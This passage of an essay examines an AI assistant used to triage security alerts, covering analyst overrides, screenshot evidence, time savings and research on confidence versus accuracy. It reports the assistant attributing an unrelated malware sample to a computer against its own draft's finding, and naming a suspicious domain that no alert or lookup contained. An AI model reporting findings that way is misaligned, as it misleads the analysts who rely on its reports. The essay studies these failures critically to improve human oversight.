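Analysts disagreed with the assistant on 36 verdicts and chose the less serious verdict in 34 of them. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign, deleting the stated doubt from the report. Fifteen of the 26 came from one signature for Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a device on a private network from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels, but so do students running their own devices, and the analysts knew how common that was at their university.

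This looks like sound local knowledge, like the knowledge that explained the "drop table" alerts, but the confidence wasn't based on any lookup. If one tunnel in a hundred belonged to an intruder, an analyst using the same reasoning would close that ticket too, and a colleague who read the report later would find no record of the assistant's doubt.

The published counts also imply that analysts changed none of the assistant's 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but people may also examine reassuring verdicts less closely. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which tested an AI agent for sorting suspicious emails, found that analysts were less diligent about emails the agent labeled harmless and agreed with it much more often than a control group did.

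On seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these to be a clear error by the assistant and considered the other six open to argument. Five of those six depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a signature for malicious traffic, and in four of those five the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

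These results don't give an error rate for the analysts or the assistant, because nobody independently re-investigated the tickets. The analysts had also read the assistant's draft before deciding. Both could be wrong on some of the 72 tickets, out of 108, where they agreed, and the analysts could have introduced new mistakes in the 36 verdicts they changed.

### What a screenshot proves

The clear error began with an alert about a Windows computer contacting a public service that shows users their own internet address. A signature fired because some password-stealing malware uses such services. For background, the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one sample of that malware.

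The assistant looked up the example's hash in VirusTotal and reported the malware as though it were on the computer, although nothing connected the two and the assistant had written in its own draft that it found no matching program activity there. A screenshot of that VirusTotal page would have been genuine, but it would have shown many engines' verdicts on a file that, as far as anyone knew, had never been on the computer.

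A screenshot is good evidence that a source displayed a result at a certain time. An analyst also needs to know whether the source is right, whether the result concerns this case, and whether the assistant left out contrary evidence. The table applies these questions to a screenshot of five detections for ReportSync.exe.

| Question | Does the screenshot answer it? | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
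| Did VirusTotal display this result? | Yes, if software captured the page directly | Open the page if there is any doubt |
| Are the five engines right? | No | Check which engines they are, then use a sandbox or the logs |
| Is this the file on the laptop? | Only if the full hash is visible | Compare it with the hash in the alert |
| Did other sources disagree? | No | Read the list of every query the assistant ran, including those that returned nothing |

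Comparing the hashes takes a few seconds and would have exposed the assistant's error, because there was no file on the Windows computer to compare with. Analysts have a harder time confirming that evidence was selected fairly. An analyst who sees three screenshots showing that an address has a bad reputation can't tell from them that a fourth service had no record of it. On 12 tickets, the assistant's tools failed to find details such as the device or its user, and the analysts added them by hand.

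Screenshots also don't help analysts check statements that lack one. On a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel, the assistant named a suspicious domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The invented name followed the same pattern as real tunnel domains, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine finding. The analyst found the error by asking where the domain had come from.

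Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. It was the right question, but this was the only invented evidence the researchers recorded in 108 tickets, and one catch is too little evidence to tell how often analysts would notice others. On 91 of the tickets, analysts sent the assistant no further message after starting the investigation. They may have read the evidence carefully and had no questions, or they may have gradually begun to skip reviews, as M6 worried would happen in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," the researchers' name for the assistant.

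### How much time the assistant saved

If a screenshot lets an analyst confirm a lookup at a glance, it should save the time needed to repeat the query. The researchers measured the time from loading each ticket into the assistant to closing it, and the median was 11.5 minutes. Before analysts had the assistant, the researchers asked them how long a ticket took by hand. The table covers the three analysts who closed more than ten tickets with the assistant.

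| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate by hand | Analyst's later estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for something new | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The overall estimate of a 30–50% time saving is based on these figures. It is plausible for A2 and A3, and the real saving might be larger, because the measured times included interruptions while the manual estimates covered only working time.

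A5's figures are harder to accept. A routine ticket takes eight minutes, so an analyst cannot save ten on it, and A5's median time with the assistant was well above eight minutes. A5 may have used the assistant mostly for complex cases, or left tickets open while doing something else. The manual times were also recalled from memory, and people who have chosen to keep using a tool are likely to think well of it.

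The totals include both the time spent checking the assistant and the time the assistant spent running queries and writing, without separating them. A2 said the assistant freed up time to investigate tickets more deeply. If so, some of the saved minutes went into better investigation and wouldn't appear as a saving. A ticket could also close quickly because the evidence was easy to confirm or because the analyst had stopped confirming it.

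### When extra confidence is useful

Analysts' confidence matters because an alert protects nobody until someone acts on it. In 2013, Target's staff received a correct alarm and did nothing. Analysts also have to defend their decisions to customers and managers, sometimes after those decisions have turned out badly. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews in which Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral candidate, examined how security professionals decide whether an AI system's findings are convincing enough to act on and defensible enough to justify later. A screenshot in a ticket can help convince an analyst to act and help justify the decision afterward.

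But a check that makes analysts equally surer of every verdict doesn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Of the 295 alarms, 95 were true and about 200 were false. Suppose analysts who see only the model's verdict would act on 30% of the true alarms and 30% of the false ones. They would respond to about 29 infections and 60 harmless files. If screenshots doubled both rates, analysts would respond to 57 infections and 120 harmless files. They would stop more attacks, but 32% of their responses would still be to real infections. The SOC could get the same result without screenshots by telling analysts to act on twice as many alerts.

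Now suppose the check raised the response rate to 80% for true alarms and only 40% for false ones. Analysts would respond to 76 infections and 80 harmless files, so 49% of their responses would be to real infections. The time spent checking would have helped them tell true alarms from false ones, which a change of policy could not do.

The quantity to measure is therefore

(rise in confidence when the verdict is right) − (rise in confidence when the verdict is wrong).

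If it is zero, the check has reassured people without informing them. If it is negative, the check has done harm.

### Studies of confidence and accuracy

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed for this calculation, although they come from members of the public answering trivia questions. The 308 participants each saw answers from an AI system, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

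| What came with the AI's answer | Confidence when the AI was right | Confidence when the AI was wrong | Participants who agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 82.8% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 5.83 | 5.61 | 76.9% |

Access to outside sources raised confidence by 0.95 points when the AI was right and 0.51 when it was wrong, a difference of 0.44. The AI's explanations raised it by 0.71 and 0.55, a difference of 0.16. By this measure, the sources helped more than the explanations, and they also reduced agreement with wrong answers.

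Even with sources, though, participants were almost as confident when the AI was wrong (5.43) as when it was right (5.50). A participant's confidence was therefore almost useless for judging whether the AI had misled them. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, which may explain why confidence started out higher for the AI's wrong answers. The ratings also include participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer and so had good reason to be confident.

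Most participants (189 of 308) got their extra confidence without opening a single source. When participants did open one, they answered correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't, and took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so a tendency for more careful people to open sources may explain part of the accuracy gap.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot whatever they liked and rate their trust in each answer. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones and some had citations taken at random from other people's questions. The researchers report that even random citations increased trust, though relevant ones increased it more. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant hovering over a link to see its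 address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the answers were correct, so their experiment can't show whether people trusted the right ones. It does show that a link can reassure someone who never follows it. A VirusTotal link attached to an alert could reassure a busy analyst in the same way. A screenshot is better because the analyst can see the result without clicking, but they still have to read it.

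Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a judgment alone, again after seeing an AI prediction, and once more after seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

Evidence from security tasks is more limited. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) asked people to identify phishing emails and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 80.1 when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong, so it gave some indication of accuracy. But individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 and 24 points, so a single rating of 75 would be little help in judging whether an answer was right.

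In other tasks, confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard recordings of human and synthetic voices of the sort that telephone fraudsters use. They classified only 37.5% of the recordings correctly, worse than guessing, yet 47% of participants were "very confident" about at least five recordings. The synthetic voices imitated the features that participants relied on to recognize a human. An attacker who knows which evidence analysts find convincing can try to imitate it too, for example by making malware behave like an ordinary installer.

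*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* is closer to SOC work. Its author, Mona Rajhans of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify 16 simulated alerts each. The AI's recommendations followed a fixed template, and only the explanation beside them varied. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar alone, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar that expanded to show a rationale. Participants' trust in the system rose in the same order, from 54 to 78 out of 100.

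Trust and accuracy rose together, as a SOC would hope. However, the four displays differed in both content and presentation, and Rajhans doesn't report trust separately for right and wrong recommendations. Some of the students accepted written rationales uncritically, which suggests that part of the extra trust went to wrong recommendations.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 non-experts who judged emails or network traffic with a language model's help. Their results improved overall, but they accepted the model's suggestions more readily when it sounded sure, whether or not it was correct. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles. Confidence scores that matched the AI's real reliability improved people's accuracy by 20%, while scores that didn't match improved it by only 2%.

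It would be risky for analysts to keep checking until they feel sure. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a version of that rule on simulated analysts, who accepted an AI system's suggested evidence only when it raised their confidence in their classification. The rule often worked, but it discarded correct answers that came with lower confidence, and applying it uncritically could make the results worse.

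None of these experiments measured professional analysts' confidence before and after they used their own lookups, sandboxes and logs. The nearest evidence is the malware game by Aonzo and colleagues, in which most novices who saw the misleading detections for WinDirStat called it malicious. The lookup may have made them more confident in this wrong verdict. A SOC could measure the change in confidence directly by mixing alerts with known answers into the queue, as Kersten and colleagues did with replayed attacks, and asking analysts how sure they are before and after each check. VirusTotal would need to be wrong on some of these alerts, because if the checks are always right, analysts' confidence will look justified no matter how they reached it.
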